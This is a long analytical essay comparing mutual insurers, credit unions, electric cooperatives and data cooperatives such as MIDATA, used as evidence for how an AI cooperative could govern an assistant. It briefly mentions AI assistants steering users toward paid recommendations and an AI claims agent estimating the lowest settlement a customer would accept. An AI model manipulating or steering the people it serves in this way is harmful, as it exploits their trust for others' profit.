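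This suggests that German mutuals are cheaper mainly because their costs are lower, not because they accept thinner margins. The lower operating expenses may be a real benefit of the mutual form. If members' weak control let managers waste money, one would expect these expenses to be higher. The lower claims are harder to interpret. Mutual customers may drive more carefully or own cheaper cars, or they may claim less because the money comes from their own company. If the difference lies in the customers' driving or cars, a careful driver might get an equally good price from a shareholder-owned insurer that assessed her risk properly.

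Mutuals have a long history of choosing their customers. *Organizational Form and Insurance Company Performance* (Born, Gentry and colleagues, 1998) describes how American textile mills and other groups began founding mutuals in the 1840s because they thought shareholder-owned insurers charged them unfairly. The mutuals screened applicants, inspected their buildings and advised them on preventing losses. Farmers in small mutuals could watch one another, and some reportedly thought it wrong to claim for minor damage.

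Born and colleagues also compared insurers' claims between 1984 and 1991, using the annual statements of almost every American property and casualty insurer. Shareholder-owned insurers generally had higher losses for a given amount of premiums, meaning more of the money went on claims. A customer might take this as a sign of better value.

Spending a larger share of premiums on claims could be a sign of low prices, but it could equally be a sign of riskier customers. Suppose three insurers each collect $1,000 in premiums, and two spend $700 on claims while the third spends $600. One of the first two may charge low prices, which would benefit any customer. The other may have drivers who crash more often, which doesn't benefit a careful driver who joins. Born and colleagues favour the explanation based on customer risk, that mutuals screen better or attract better risks, but add that it isn't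 clear whether mutuals pass the savings on to their members.

The finding also depends on the method of comparison. In unadjusted totals, mutuals spent a larger share of premiums on car damage claims in every year of the study. In 1991, for example, they spent 59 cents of each dollar, compared with 55 for shareholder-owned insurers. NAMIC's 2018 totals for all property and casualty insurance also show mutuals spending a larger share, 73.0 cents compared with 70.2, including the cost of handling claims. Born and colleagues found no consistent difference in underwriting profitability between the two forms once they allowed for size, state and year.

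### Staying in a market that loses money

Born and colleagues' most consistent result was that shareholder-owned insurers cut back more than mutuals after a bad year, in all eight types of insurance studied. For each insurer, state and type of insurance, the researchers compared claims per premium dollar with the state average, then measured how much business the insurer wrote there the next year.

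The difference was small. When an insurer's claims ratio was twice as high relative to the state average, a shareholder-owned insurer wrote about 2% less home insurance the next year than a mutual in the same position, and about 6% less cover for damage to private cars. Shareholder-owned insurers owned by a mutual typically fell about halfway between. The figures combine price with the number of policies, so an insurer that raised its prices and lost customers might appear unchanged.

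A mutual that stays in a losing market helps its members there at the expense of its other members. Born and colleagues note that policyholders in a profitable state would gain if their mutual pulled out of an unprofitable one. Like the driver whose insurance purchase paid a commission to the whole cooperative, the members in the losing state are a minority, but here the minority benefits at the majority's expense. The majority could vote to end the arrangement.

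State Farm has recently been in this position in California. State Farm General, its home insurance subsidiary there, stopped taking new applications in May 2023. In March 2024 it announced that it would not renew about 72,000 policies, about 30,000 on houses and similar property and the rest on apartment buildings. Allstate, which has shareholders, had already stopped selling new home policies in the state. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, State Farm General asked for an emergency price rise, and in May the state's insurance commissioner approved an average increase of 17% for homeowners. The parent agreed to lend the subsidiary $400 million.

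The loan showed loyalty, but a parent with shareholders might also have made it, since the subsidiary was an asset worth protecting. The withdrawal looks much like Allstate's. Policyholders' ownership was also less direct than the State Farm name suggests, because State Farm General is a company with shares, which the parent owns. A Californian who had only a home policy would ordinarily have no vote in the parent. An AI cooperative that served some of its users through a subsidiary could also leave them without a vote.

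### Complaints, lawsuits and refunds

A customer has the least power when she makes a claim. She has already paid, she may need the money urgently, and the insurer knows far more than she does about what similar claims are worth. According to Florida court records, the consultancy McKinsey built software to help Allstate and other insurers predict the lowest settlement a customer would accept, given how quickly she needed the money. An AI agent that handled claims and could read a customer's messages might make the same estimate more accurately.

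*The Ownership Complaint Gap* (2019) compares complaints to American state regulators about mutual and shareholder-owned insurers, and finds a gap of 21% a year in the mutuals' favour. Shareholder-owned insurers may attract people who complain more, so the study also examines how often regulators upheld the complaints, and what happened after natural disasters, which create claims that have little to do with the kind of customer an insurer attracts.

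The gap widened when insurers were close to insolvency and when they faced more competition. An insurer's customers are unlikely to become more quarrelsome just because its finances have weakened, so the insolvency result suggests that the two kinds of insurer treat customers differently. The competition result counts against the argument that competition alone would keep AI providers honest. Insurers compete most on price, which customers can see, and an insurer that cuts its price to win customers may try to recover the money when they make claims.

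*The Effect of Ownership Structure on Insurance Company Litigation Strategy* (Kerr, 2005) found that in federal lawsuits over insurance contracts, mutuals were generally more likely to settle than to go to trial. A settlement gets money to the customer sooner, though it may be less than a court would have awarded. InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers with stockholders pay out less to Florida drivers, study says* reports a similar contrast in car insurance. Both findings are less persuasive than the complaints study because payouts and settlements depend on the kinds of claims each insurer receives.

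Members' refunds, which insurers call policyholder dividends, are small. NAMIC puts them at 1.1% of premiums for mutuals in 2018 and 0.2% for shareholder-owned insurers, or $11 compared with $2 on a $1,000 policy. This comparison leaves out what shareholder-owned insurers pay their shareholders. Zou and colleagues (2009) found that American property and casualty mutuals paid out significantly less in dividends than shareholder-owned insurers did. A member who expects a regular cheque is likely to be disappointed, although the mutual may use the money it keeps to hold down prices or strengthen its reserves.

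Mutuals seem to be safer. *Ownership and risk in the German insurance market*, an article on the website of ICMIF, the international mutual insurers' federation, compares the balance sheets of 62 German insurers and finds that shareholder-owned insurers take higher risks. Born and colleagues cite an independent American study by Lamm-Tennant and Starks with similar findings. One reason may be that shareholders can gain from taking risks with customers' premiums. Another may be that a mutual can't sell shares to recover from a mistake, in which case it is cautious more out of necessity than out of loyalty to its members.

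### Are mutuals wasteful?

Economists long expected mutuals to cost more to run, because their managers don't have to fear a takeover. Schaper's *Stock versus mutual insurers* reviews the studies that tested this. A few, including one of American property and casualty insurers by Cummins, Weiss and Zi (1999), found mutuals less cost-efficient. Most did not, and some found them more efficient.

Schaper then asks whether the two kinds of insurer became more alike between 2002 and 2015. He compares each insurer with the best performers among insurers that have similar resources and provide similar amounts of insurance. He scores each insurer twice, once against its own kind and once against all insurers, and divides the second score by the first. If a mutual scored 0.80 against other mutuals and 0.72 against all insurers, its ratio would be 0.9. A ratio of 1 would mean the best mutuals did as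 well as the best insurers of any kind. In the United States, the ratios were already high in 2002 and stayed high. In the European Union, they moved closer to 1, especially for insurers that started further below it.

Part of the earlier evidence may have overstated how efficient mutuals were. Some European countries taxed them lightly or let them hold less capital until these privileges ended in the 2000s. These studies count capital as a resource, so an insurer allowed to hold less of it appears more efficient. Mutuals' performance after the rules became more equal is therefore better evidence, and it gives little support to the idea that customer ownership is inherently wasteful.

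The convergence may also mean that mutuals have become more like their rivals in other ways. Hetherington, a legal scholar whom Born and colleagues cite, argued that managers of mutuals behave like entrenched managers of shareholder-owned companies, because a policyholder's stake lasts only as long as her policy and she can't increase it by buying more shares.

### When mutuals convert

In a demutualisation, members exchange their stake for shares, cash or better policy terms. Managers usually give access to capital as the reason, and Viswanathan and Cummins (2003) identified it as a major motive. The American Academy of Actuaries adds that the mutual form is a disadvantage in mergers, which firms use to gain scale. Zanjani (2007) found that American mutual life insurers flourished where states required little capital from new insurers, and that rising requirements seem to have hurt them.

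The need for capital may not fully explain why mutuals convert to shareholder ownership. Carson and colleagues (1998) found that free cash flow, the money a firm has left after funding its worthwhile investments, helped predict which mutuals would convert. A mutual with plenty of spare cash doesn't obviously need outside investors, but it has a large surplus that someone could claim.

Policyholders at the time of conversion receive that surplus. Former members who helped build it usually get nothing, and future customers lose the benefit of owning it. Even current members may not get its full value. Viswanathan (2006) found that converted mutuals sold their first shares for significantly less than they were worth, and Lai and colleagues (2008) confirmed the result.

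Suppose a mutual worth $900 million gives its members 90 million shares, each worth $10, and sells another 30 million to investors at $8. The sale raises $240 million, so the company is now worth $1,140 million, or $9.50 a share. The new investors gain $45 million, and the members lose the same amount.

Managers can also gain from conversion. Born and colleagues mention widespread allegations that insiders enriched themselves when American savings banks gave up mutual ownership. They observe that much of a bank's value seemed to appear almost overnight, and suggest that the mutual form may not have been the best. But some of that value may have already existed in a stake that members could not sell. Giving managers shares ties their pay more closely to the company's performance, and some mutuals do this without converting by letting managers buy shares in a subsidiary.

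It is much less clear whether customers pay more after a mutual converts, because the research concentrates on motives, share prices and efficiency. McNamara and Rhee (1992) found that the prospect of greater efficiency seemed to be an important reason for converting, while Jeng and colleagues (2007) found mixed results on whether efficiency improved. Even if it did, customers might not benefit, since an insurer with shareholders can keep the savings. Mutuals that convert also differ from those that don't, as with credit unions that became banks, so a later price rise would be hard to blame on the change of owner alone.

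Of the benefits an AI cooperative might offer, the evidence on insurers best supports fairer treatment after the customer has paid. This matters because customers rarely find out about steering or unfair claims decisions, which makes both profitable. There is also reasonable evidence for greater caution about risk. The evidence for lower prices is weaker, since much of the price gap in Germany may come from the customers and reserves that mutuals already had. There is very little evidence for large refunds or protection against a withdrawal of service. If an ordinary vote can turn a cooperative's surplus into shares, a successful cooperative will eventually attract people who want to hold that vote, and its members at the time may have good financial reasons to approve the conversion.

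## How far members control the firms they own

Members can block a conversion to shareholder ownership, or remove a board that serves them badly, only if enough of them vote, and few do. Tuteur's *Get Out the Vote* puts turnout in cooperatives' leadership elections at between 2% and 14%. His company sells election software, which gives him a reason to emphasize low turnout, but most other turnout figures for customer-owned firms are similar or lower.

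CUES, an association of credit union executives, found that turnout averaged 5.1% over 16 years of the online elections it runs. Credit unions with fewer than 25,000 members averaged 10%, those with 100,000 to 499,000 averaged 1.8%, and those with more than half a million averaged 0.2% or 0.3%. An average across credit unions therefore overstates the share of members who vote, because small credit unions count as much as large ones. If one credit union has 10,000 members and 10% turnout, and another has a million members and 0.3% turnout, their average turnout is about 5%, but only 0.4% of their combined members voted.

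Electric cooperatives, the customer-owned utilities that supply much of rural America, do little better. According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016), more than 70% had turnout below 10%. Smith's *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* (2026) compares this with off-year city elections, where turnout is often at least 20%.

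High turnout can also overstate how many members take part. Citizens Electric in Missouri regularly recorded more than 90%, but its board appoints a committee that votes on behalf of any member who has ever signed a proxy (a form letting someone else cast her vote), unless she revokes it or returns a ballot herself.

### The Wisconsin survey

*2024 Findings from the Cooperative Governance Research Initiative* (Berner and Liang, 2025) gives the most detailed recent account of how American cooperatives govern themselves. The University of Wisconsin Center for Cooperatives sent a questionnaire to 3,594 cooperatives, credit unions and mutual insurers in 2024, and 436 of them (12%) gave usable answers. Chief executives filled in about three-quarters of the completed questionnaires. Firms that answer a long survey about governance probably take it more seriously than firms that don't, so the results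 may make cooperatives look better governed than they are.

| Type of cooperative | Number in survey | Average turnout at last board election and annual meeting | Let members attend board meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 71 | 81–84% | 34% |
| Purchasing or shared services | 17 | 50–52% | 35% |
| Housing | 10 | 38–49% | 80% |
| Producer or marketing | 45 | 17–28% | 22% |
| Mutual insurer | 44 | 12% | 28% |
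| Consumer | 230 | 8–11% | 59% |

Size explains much of the difference. The typical worker cooperative in the survey had seven members, few enough to make most decisions together, while the typical consumer cooperative had 8,900. Worker-members also depend on the firm for their living. An AI cooperative with thousands of individual subscribers would belong in the bottom row. Schneider's proposed cooperative of universities might give its members more control, because it would have fewer of them, each with a large bill and staff to read the contract.

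### How boards choose their successors

Of the cooperatives that elect a board, 55% had not held a contested election in the previous three years. Two-thirds had a nominating committee, which the board usually appoints. Fewer than 30% of these committees were responsible for recruiting several candidates for a seat, and 23% proposed an uncontested slate. Most cooperatives (83%) looked for candidates among the acquaintances of current directors.

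Credit unions follow the same pattern. *Corporate Governance in Canadian and US Credit Unions*, from the industry's research institute, Filene, warns of a "troubling drift" away from democratic governance. A blog summary, Credit Union Watch's *Filene* (2015), adds that the vast majority of credit unions had only as many candidates as vacancies. In American Banker's *CU Board Elections*, Filene's research director says that candidates without the committee's endorsement often have to collect many signatures, and that the endorsed candidate usually wins.

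Some credit union elections may have only one candidate per seat because directors are mostly unpaid and carry legal responsibility for large sums, so a committee may struggle to find even one good candidate. Other cooperative elections are contested. Dennis Dollar, who ran a Mississippi credit union in the 1990s, told American Banker that it held contested elections almost every year and that incumbents lost twice. At New Hampshire Electric Cooperative in June 2026, six people ran for three seats and two newcomers won, according to The Laconia Daily Sun (2026). But a single-candidate election gives members no way to object, whatever the reason for it.

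A challenger can change a board's behaviour without winning. In 2009 Randy Wilson collected more than 500 signatures to run for the board of Jackson Energy in Kentucky, where nobody had opposed a sitting director in 71 years. He lost 740 to 151, with turnout under 2%, after the cooperative had gathered hundreds of proxies and handed them to members at the meeting. Soon afterwards Jackson Energy banned proxies and adopted the energy-saving loans he had campaigned for, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. A newcomer defeated an incumbent in 2013.

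### Votes to merge

A small fraction of a credit union's members can approve a merger that ends it and transfers its reserves to another credit union. CUSO Magazine's *Credit Union Merger Voting Turnout Paints Ugly Picture* describes two such votes. Turnout was 8.0% at Washtenaw in Michigan. At Sperry Associates in New York, which had 16,303 members, 1,166 voted to join the much larger PenFed and 677 voted against. Federal rules require at least 20% of members to vote before a credit union can sell itself to a bank, but set no minimum turnout for a merger with another credit union.

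Credit union members sometimes vote down mergers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County credit union members vote down a proposed merger* (2025) reports that members of Spirit Financial in Pennsylvania rejected one in December 2025, with more than 400 of some 500 voters opposed, by one member's count. About 13% of members voted. The proposed partner had won 12 of its previous 13 merger votes. The next month, members of Fort Financial in Indiana rejected a merger that their board had recommended, according to CU Times' *Fort Financial FCU Members Reject Merger With INOVA FCU* (2026).

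Managers may have more at stake in a merger than members do. *The Member's Voice On a Merger* (Filson, 2026) reprints a member's post about CALCOE, a 4,000-member credit union in Washington state that a much larger one absorbed in March 2026. The post lists two retention bonuses of $13,600 each for the chief executive, a higher salary and a benefit that could pay $30,000 a year for up to 20 years. Members received no payout. They became members of the larger credit union, which gave them a claim on a much bigger pool of reserves, but they can't sell that claim and their votes now count for less.

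Members may not learn how close a merger vote was. First Tech, whose merger created a credit union with nearly two million members, said that its members had "overwhelmingly approved" it but refused to give CU Times (2025) the tally. In February 2026 the regulator, NCUA (2026), decided in another requester's appeal that merger vote totals are not confidential business information, and released them.

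### Control without a takeover

*Democracy and Dysfunction* (Jeter, Thomas and Wells, 2018) explains how managers of electric cooperatives can gain control without buying it, as someone in an investor-owned firm usually must. Each member has one vote, so nobody can build up a stake large enough to make watching the managers worthwhile. Members can't sell their share of the cooperative's equity, which averaged $2,894, so there is no share price to fall when managers do badly. State law and the cooperatives' own defence fund have also kept outside bidders away. Jeter and colleagues cite a count of only twelve successful takeovers up to the 1980s, the last in 1972.

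When few members vote, employees and their relatives can decide an election. In a cooperative of 20,000 members where 2% vote, 201 votes are enough to win a seat, and 70 employees who each bring two relatives can supply 210. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Aiming Higher* reports long-standing concern about employees' share of the vote in credit unions. Smith points out that incumbents can also benefit when too few members attend to meet the quorum, the minimum number for a valid meeting, because directors typically stay in office if no valid election is held.

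One Alabama cooperative held no board elections for 38 years. At Choctaw Electric in Oklahoma, the board raised bills and gave the chief executive $2.1 million. At Pedernales Electric in Texas, members and local newspapers exposed a manager who was stealing hundreds of thousands of dollars, and lawsuits and pressure from legislators drove the board out. These are the worst cases from a sector of about 900 cooperatives, so they are not evidence of how common such abuse is.

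Small shareholders don't vote much either. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) cites turnout among publicly tradable shares of 17% in France, 10% in Germany and 4% in Italy, and notes that people with larger holdings vote more. But passive shareholders, unlike passive cooperative members, benefit from the attention of others. Large investors vote, bidders look for badly run companies, and shareholders can sell in minutes at a price that reflects what better-informed people think.

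But that protection is for her investment. Shareholders who watch an AI company's managers closely will press them harder for the commission on the driver's insurance policy, not for honest advice. Jeter and colleagues propose letting outsiders bid for electric cooperatives, which might well get rid of lazy managers. Allowing such bids for an AI cooperative would defeat its purpose, because a bidder would be paying for the chance to collect the commissions. Their alternative, a stronger regulator, would suit one better.

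### Satisfied members and confident boards

Credit union members seem happy. In 2025, the market research firm J.D. Power scored credit unions 74 points above banks for satisfaction on a 1,000-point scale, and credit unions led on all seven dimensions it measured, including trust (America's Credit Unions, *Credit unions lead banks in all seven dimensions of consumer satisfaction survey*, 2025). J.D. Power's *Credit Unions Continue to Outperform Banks in Satisfaction* (2026) puts the lead at 68 points, 725 to 657.

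These scores cover only the 29 largest credit unions, where turnout is probably lowest. So members can be satisfied with a firm they barely govern. They may like its rates, staff or branches, and they can't be dissatisfied with problems they haven't noticed. Navy Federal ranked third in 2026, in a survey that began about two months after regulators ordered it to refund overdraft fees. Only 39% of members said they completely understood their credit union's fees, down from 44% a year earlier. Satisfaction would be an even weaker test of an AI assistant, since shoppers in the eBook experiment rated chatbots more highly than search even when the chatbots were steering them.

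Cooperatives' ratings of their own boards are no more reliable. In the Wisconsin survey, 63% of cooperatives were very or extremely confident that their board had the right mix of people, and 86% rated their delivery of value to members as good or better. Yet only 52% thought that most of their directors had the training and knowledge to supervise managers, and 43% never evaluated the board as a whole. These ratings usually came from the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to supervise.

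In *Tracking the Relationship Between Credit Union Governance and Performance*, Fullbrook found that credit union directors who thought their governance was good also thought their credit unions performed well. But when he compared their answers with seven years of returns on assets, he found no correlation. The only practice strongly linked to returns was having what the board considered an effective evaluation of the chief executive.

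Even that result is hard to interpret, because a credit union that passes its surplus to members through better rates reports a lower return. *Ownership dispersion and performance in cooperative banking* has the same problem. It covered 241 small Italian banks and found that those with more members were more profitable. An earlier study of Finnish banks had found the same, and one of Austrian banks had found the opposite. A better test would compare turnout or contested seats with the prices members pay and how the firm treats them when something goes wrong.

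### Leaving instead of voting

Members may not need to vote, because they can move their money if a credit union treats them badly, and it has no shareholders to enrich at their expense. There is good evidence for this. DeYoung and colleagues found that credit unions pass most of the profit they forgo to their depositors. They do so with turnout below 10%, so high turnout can't be the main reason.

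Many members also take some of their business elsewhere. More than half of those in the 2026 satisfaction survey had a checking account at another institution. However, a member who leaves gives up her claim on the reserves, and an electricity customer can't leave without moving house or going off the grid.

Managers can't pay themselves dividends, but the payments at CALCOE and Choctaw show that money can reach them in other ways. They can also spend the surplus on growth. For a credit union this may be fairly harmless, since the easiest way to grow is to offer better rates, which members want.

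An assistant might gain users by being agreeable and quick while its recommendations got worse without users noticing. A manager who wanted more subscribers would have a strong reason to fix a slow assistant but little reason to refuse a hidden commission that kept subscriptions cheap. The threat that users will leave pushes managers to fix the faults users notice, so members need some other form of control over the rest.

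### Decisions for an assistant that changes every month

An AI cooperative's instructions, tools and models could change monthly. A member who studied each change for 15 minutes before voting would spend three hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time would cost $60, more than twice the $25 assumed for owning the firm in the hypothetical table of ownership costs. Most members would stop voting, leaving the few who continued to decide for everyone.

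Letting members vote in the chat window would help only partly, because they would still have to work to understand the question. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could vote to reward those who contributed to the group. When voting cost more, more of them abstained and they contributed less. But *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) notes that turnout is low even in DAOs, online organisations whose members vote over the internet.

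It makes more sense to divide the decisions by how often they arise, how many people they bind and how much study they need.

| Method | Decisions it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of all members | Whether to accept commissions, who gets refunds, mergers, conversion | Few vote, and a majority can exploit a minority |
| Elected board | Choice of model and host, budget, urgent changes to instructions, supervision of the manager | Directors may depend on the manager for information |
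| Randomly chosen panel | How the assistant handles politics, when it should refuse, whether past recommendations were fair | Staff may choose what the panel sees, and members can't vote it out |
| Individual setting | Tone, spending limits, how long to keep old chats | Most people may leave the default alone |

A vote of all members works best for a few rules that are easy to understand and seldom change. A minimum turnout is useful for these rules because they stay as they are if too few people vote. The same requirement can backfire in board elections by leaving the incumbents in place, as it does in electric cooperatives. An AI cooperative could therefore require 20% turnout to abolish its ban on commissions but set no minimum for electing directors.

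The board should make the monthly changes, partly because someone has to test them. In the flight experiment, an instruction to serve the customer made some models steer customers more, which members voting on the wording could not have known. The board also needs its own source of information about the assistant, such as an auditor who reports to it directly, so that it doesn't have to rely on the manager's account when judging the manager.

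A panel drawn by lot could take on questions that need several days' study and have no technical answer. If a rule about refusing medical questions affected one member in ten, a random panel of 50 would include about five affected members, and would include none only about once in 200 draws. An open vote with 2% turnout offers no such assurance, because voters select themselves. Cooperatives have mostly relied on elections, so this argument rests on probability rather than their experience. Paying panellists would matter, because a panel limited to people who can spare several unpaid days would no longer be random.

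Individual settings remove the need for agreement, but only where one member's choice doesn't affect others. A member can decide how much her agent may spend without asking her, but she shouldn't be able to let it send a thousand unwanted messages, because the complaints would also affect other members. If most members never change the default settings, the defaults matter about as much as rules. The panel is better placed than the manager to choose them, since a default that shares members' data or allows sponsored results could bring in money while appearing to leave everyone free to refuse.

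## What became of data trusts and data cooperatives

People formed organisations to share control of their personal data years before anyone founded an AI cooperative. Like AI cooperatives, these organisations had to raise money without shareholders and get the attention of busy members. One of them has been running for eleven years.

### Two designs from 2019

*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposes that people hand their data rights to a trustee, who would use them for thousands of people at once. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a person can ask a company for a copy of her data, move some of it to a competitor and sometimes have it erased. People seldom use these rights. The paper cites a study in which some large organisations had never received a request for a copy, more than fifteen years after the right came in. A trustee who could withdraw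 the data of 50,000 people might get a response from a company that ignored one person's complaint.

The trustee wouldn't need to collect the data, which could stay where it was or go to another trust that specialised in storage. If a hospital or a company asked to use it, the trustee would decide according to the trust's written terms. Members would mainly decide which trust to join, since one might open health records to medical researchers while another sought the best financial return. They could switch if their views changed. Patients often have to decide about research just after learning they may be seriously ill, and choosing a trust would let them think about it earlier.

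A trustee could draw a salary but couldn't profit from the trust. If a member sued, the trustee would have to prove that she had acted loyally and prudently. Delacroix and Lawrence argue that companies that collect data can't act as trustees. A doctor who makes money from the drugs she prescribes breaches her duty to her patients, and a company that has to earn money for its shareholders from users' data has the same conflict. If they are right, the fiduciary duty that Erickson proposes for AI companies would either forbid the $60 insurance commission or be too weak to count as loyalty.

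Hardjono and Pentland (2019), in *Data Cooperatives*, propose a larger role for members. Each member keeps copies of her data in a personal store, at the cooperative or elsewhere, and the data never leaves it. An outsider with a question sends a program to the data. The cooperative checks the program for bias and privacy risks, explains it in plain language and asks members for permission to run it on their stores. By default the outsider gets only a combined answer, such as the average hourly pay of ride-hailing drivers in one part of a city. The answer has to cover enough people that nobody can work out an individual's data from it. If only two drivers contribute and the average is $21, the one who earns $18 can work out that the other earns $24.

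Hardjono and Pentland did not want the cooperative to make money by selling data. Drivers would find out whether they were underpaid, and the cooperative could use what it learned about its members to negotiate discounts for them, for example on health services. A member who wanted a car loan could have the cooperative run a program on her records and send the lender a signed statement of her income, which would expire quickly and be valid only for that loan. Hardjono and Pentland thought credit unions could offer all this soon, because they had almost 100 million American members and mostly ran on shared software.

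The cooperative would take much more of its members' time than the trust. If it received 40 requests a year and a member spent five minutes on each, she would spend more than three hours a year, about as long as she would need to follow monthly changes to an assistant. With a trust, she would make one decision and then rely on the trustee.

The trust also needed a change in the law. The GDPR lets a nonprofit lodge a complaint on someone's behalf, but Delacroix and Lawrence noted that people couldn't delegate their rights to copy, move or erase their data. They also left open who would pay for a trustee's liability insurance. Without insurance, a member who won a lawsuit against a careless trustee might be unable to collect damages.

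Published results from a working trust of this kind are hard to find. The term "data trust" is more common than the legal arrangement, and Delacroix and Lawrence were already complaining in 2019 that others used it for standard data-sharing agreements between organisations.

### MIDATA

In *Cooperative*, MIDATA describes itself as a Swiss nonprofit, founded in 2015, that stores people's health data and lets them choose which research projects may use it. ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences developed its software, and hospitals and research groups connect their own apps to it. According to MIDATA's *Research & Partners*, patients who have had a gastric bypass record their weight and fitness at home for their doctors at Bern University Hospital, and people with multiple sclerosis in Zurich use a tablet app that measures their mental and physical abilities to test how well a treatment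 is working.

An ethics board elected by the members must approve a request for data before each account holder decides whether to share. This adds a screening step to Hardjono and Pentland's design, so people don't have to judge every proposal from scratch.

People can use MIDATA without owning part of it. MIDATA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that people open a free account by joining a project, and that the account doesn't make them members. Membership costs a one-time fee of 40 Swiss francs and brings one vote at the general assembly. Account holders have the same rights over their data whether or not they join, so membership only adds a say in the organisation. MIDATA's registered purposes include encouraging account holders to become members, according to *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, a company listing on onlineinfo.ch that showed the cooperative as active in June 2026.

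MIDATA's FAQ doesn't give the number of members or the cooperative's income. The membership fee can't be the main source of money, because even 10,000 members would have paid only 400,000 francs in total over the cooperative's whole life. MIDATA says the fee covers part of the cost of administration, such as holding the assembly.

Account holders earn nothing either. MIDATA compares sharing health data to giving blood, and argues that payment could attract people who don't have the illness under study or tempt participants to report too often. Any surplus goes back into the platform and its charitable aims. Future patients therefore gain the most, and many of them will never have an account. Helping them is a good reason to share data, but it gives account holders little reason to attend an assembly.

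MIDATA's *My Data* reports that an app on MIDATA's platform won a medical award in March 2026. It also quotes a 2026 comparison of health data organisations by Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski, who judged that MIDATA's model "empowers the people involved the most". MIDATA chose the quotation, and the judgement is about the powers people have, whether or not they use them.

### Newer ventures

*How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law et al., 2025) drew on interviews and a workshop with about 40 practitioners and found that organisations founded as data cooperatives were "still largely in the developmental stage". The Project Liberty Institute, which promotes a less centralised internet, published the study with the Decentralization Research Center. Founders or close partners wrote most of the case studies, which are therefore better evidence of what each venture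 intended than of what it achieved.

| Venture | Start | Who controls it | Where the money comes from | State in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala Food Platform, India | 2020 | The state government, with a local cooperative bank and self-help groups | The state | Tried out in one area |
| Credit Union Data Exchange, US | 2023 | Credit union leaders | Sales of pooled data | Operating |
| TRANSFER Data Trust, digital art | Gallery 2013, moving to a cooperative since 2023 | The artists | Foundation grants, with sales commissions planned | About to incorporate |
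| User Cooperative, web browser | 2025 | Its members, but only after 1.5 million have joined | Voluntary contributions, with advertising planned | Building its browser |

The Credit Union Data Exchange comes closest to what Hardjono and Pentland hoped credit unions would do, but it drops some of the protections in their design. Credit unions upload their members' data to a shared system that removes identifying details. Approved outsiders, including investors and retailers, can pay to use the combined data, and the credit unions share the revenue left after costs. Members can influence the exchange only by voting for their credit union's directors, who choose the managers, who may have a voice in the exchange.

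Driver's Seat, a cooperative for ride-hailing drivers, is the nearest real counterpart to Hardjono and Pentland's example. By 2025 it had moved to the Workers' Algorithm Observatory at Princeton University. Princeton may keep the cooperative's tools running, but drivers don't elect the university's managers.

These examples can't show how often data cooperatives fail, because a venture that closes usually stops updating its website and drops out of the surveys, while MIDATA appears repeatedly. *The Academic Viewpoint on Patient Data Ownership*, a 2020 review, found only three publications that discussed real applications, one of which was about MIDATA. The New York Times also used MIDATA as its example in February 2026. *Data cooperative* points out that many organisations that call themselves data cooperatives aren't legally cooperatives, so even a list of ventures would be hard to compile.

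The case studies also don't compare members with similar people who didn't join. The clearest benefit they report is in Kerala, where farmers who enter their data get information about buyers and can sell above the market price. The platform pays the higher price as an incentive to take part, so that price isn't evidence that pooling the data made anyone's crop more valuable.

### The price of one person's data

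User Cooperative shows why income is hard to find. It plans to give away a web browser, earn money from search engines and targeted advertising, and pay its profit to members by the formula

member's dividend = year's profit × (member's clicks ÷ all members' clicks)

Members cannot vote until the cooperative has 1.5 million members and has taken in $15 million in total. That is $10 per member, before costs and possibly over several years. This suggests how small dividends could be while members wait for a vote, though the threshold isn't a forecast.

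Matt Martensen, the cooperative's founder, notes that Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year for searches in Safari, which has 18% of the market, and pays Mozilla about $500 million for Firefox, which has 3%. Apple gets about $1.1 billion for each percentage point of the market, and Mozilla about $170 million. Differences between their users may explain some of the gap, but part of it is probably due to bargaining power, and a new cooperative would have less bargaining power than either company.

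The formula also rewards members for viewing advertisements, because it counts an ad view as a click. Members would own the browser but still depend on the business that makes steering profitable. Applied to the insurance example, User Cooperative would pool the commission and divide it among members according to their use.

Money is also short at the start, before there is any profit to share. TRANSFER has relied on foundation grants and User Cooperative on gifts, while established cooperatives have had other ways to pay for expensive equipment.

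Sharing data is difficult even for willing institutions in much the same business. Nicole and colleagues describe it as legally and technically hard for American credit unions. The exchange spreads the cost of analysis and privacy compliance, which a small credit union would struggle to pay alone. Individuals have more basic trouble. *SALUSCOOP* (Guanyabens, 2020), an account of a Barcelona health data cooperative by its own representative, reports that people often can't get their data in practice, whatever their legal rights. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which companies sometimes produced data only after a second request. A company may also take a month to answer, whereas a working data trust would ideally get the answer in milliseconds.

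Personal data often describes several people. A woman who gives her genome to a cooperative also reveals something about her brother, who may have refused to join. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest special family trusts for such cases, but don't claim to have solved the problem.

### The Data Governance Act

The European Union tried to make these organisations easier to trust through its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. The Act regulates neutral intermediaries that help people and companies share data, including data cooperatives. *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing* quotes the original proposal, in which a cooperative would help members make informed choices and negotiate terms "before they consent". Because members would still give consent themselves, this model fits Hardjono and Pentland's cooperative better than Delacroix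 and Lawrence's trust, in which the trustee exercises members' rights for them.

The Act requires go-betweens to notify the authorities and to keep the service in a separate legal entity. *Data Intermediation Services*, a guide from the web analytics company SealMetrics, reports that only 27 had registered, compared with the 100 to 150 expected. That count covers every kind of go-between, so the number of data cooperatives must be smaller. SealMetrics blames the burden of registration, but the experience of data cooperatives makes it at least as likely that few such businesses were viable.

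In late 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would merge the Act into a broader data law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Registration would become voluntary, and only registered providers could call themselves recognised in the EU, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The package would also remove the separate-entity rule. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the trust label could become one in name only.

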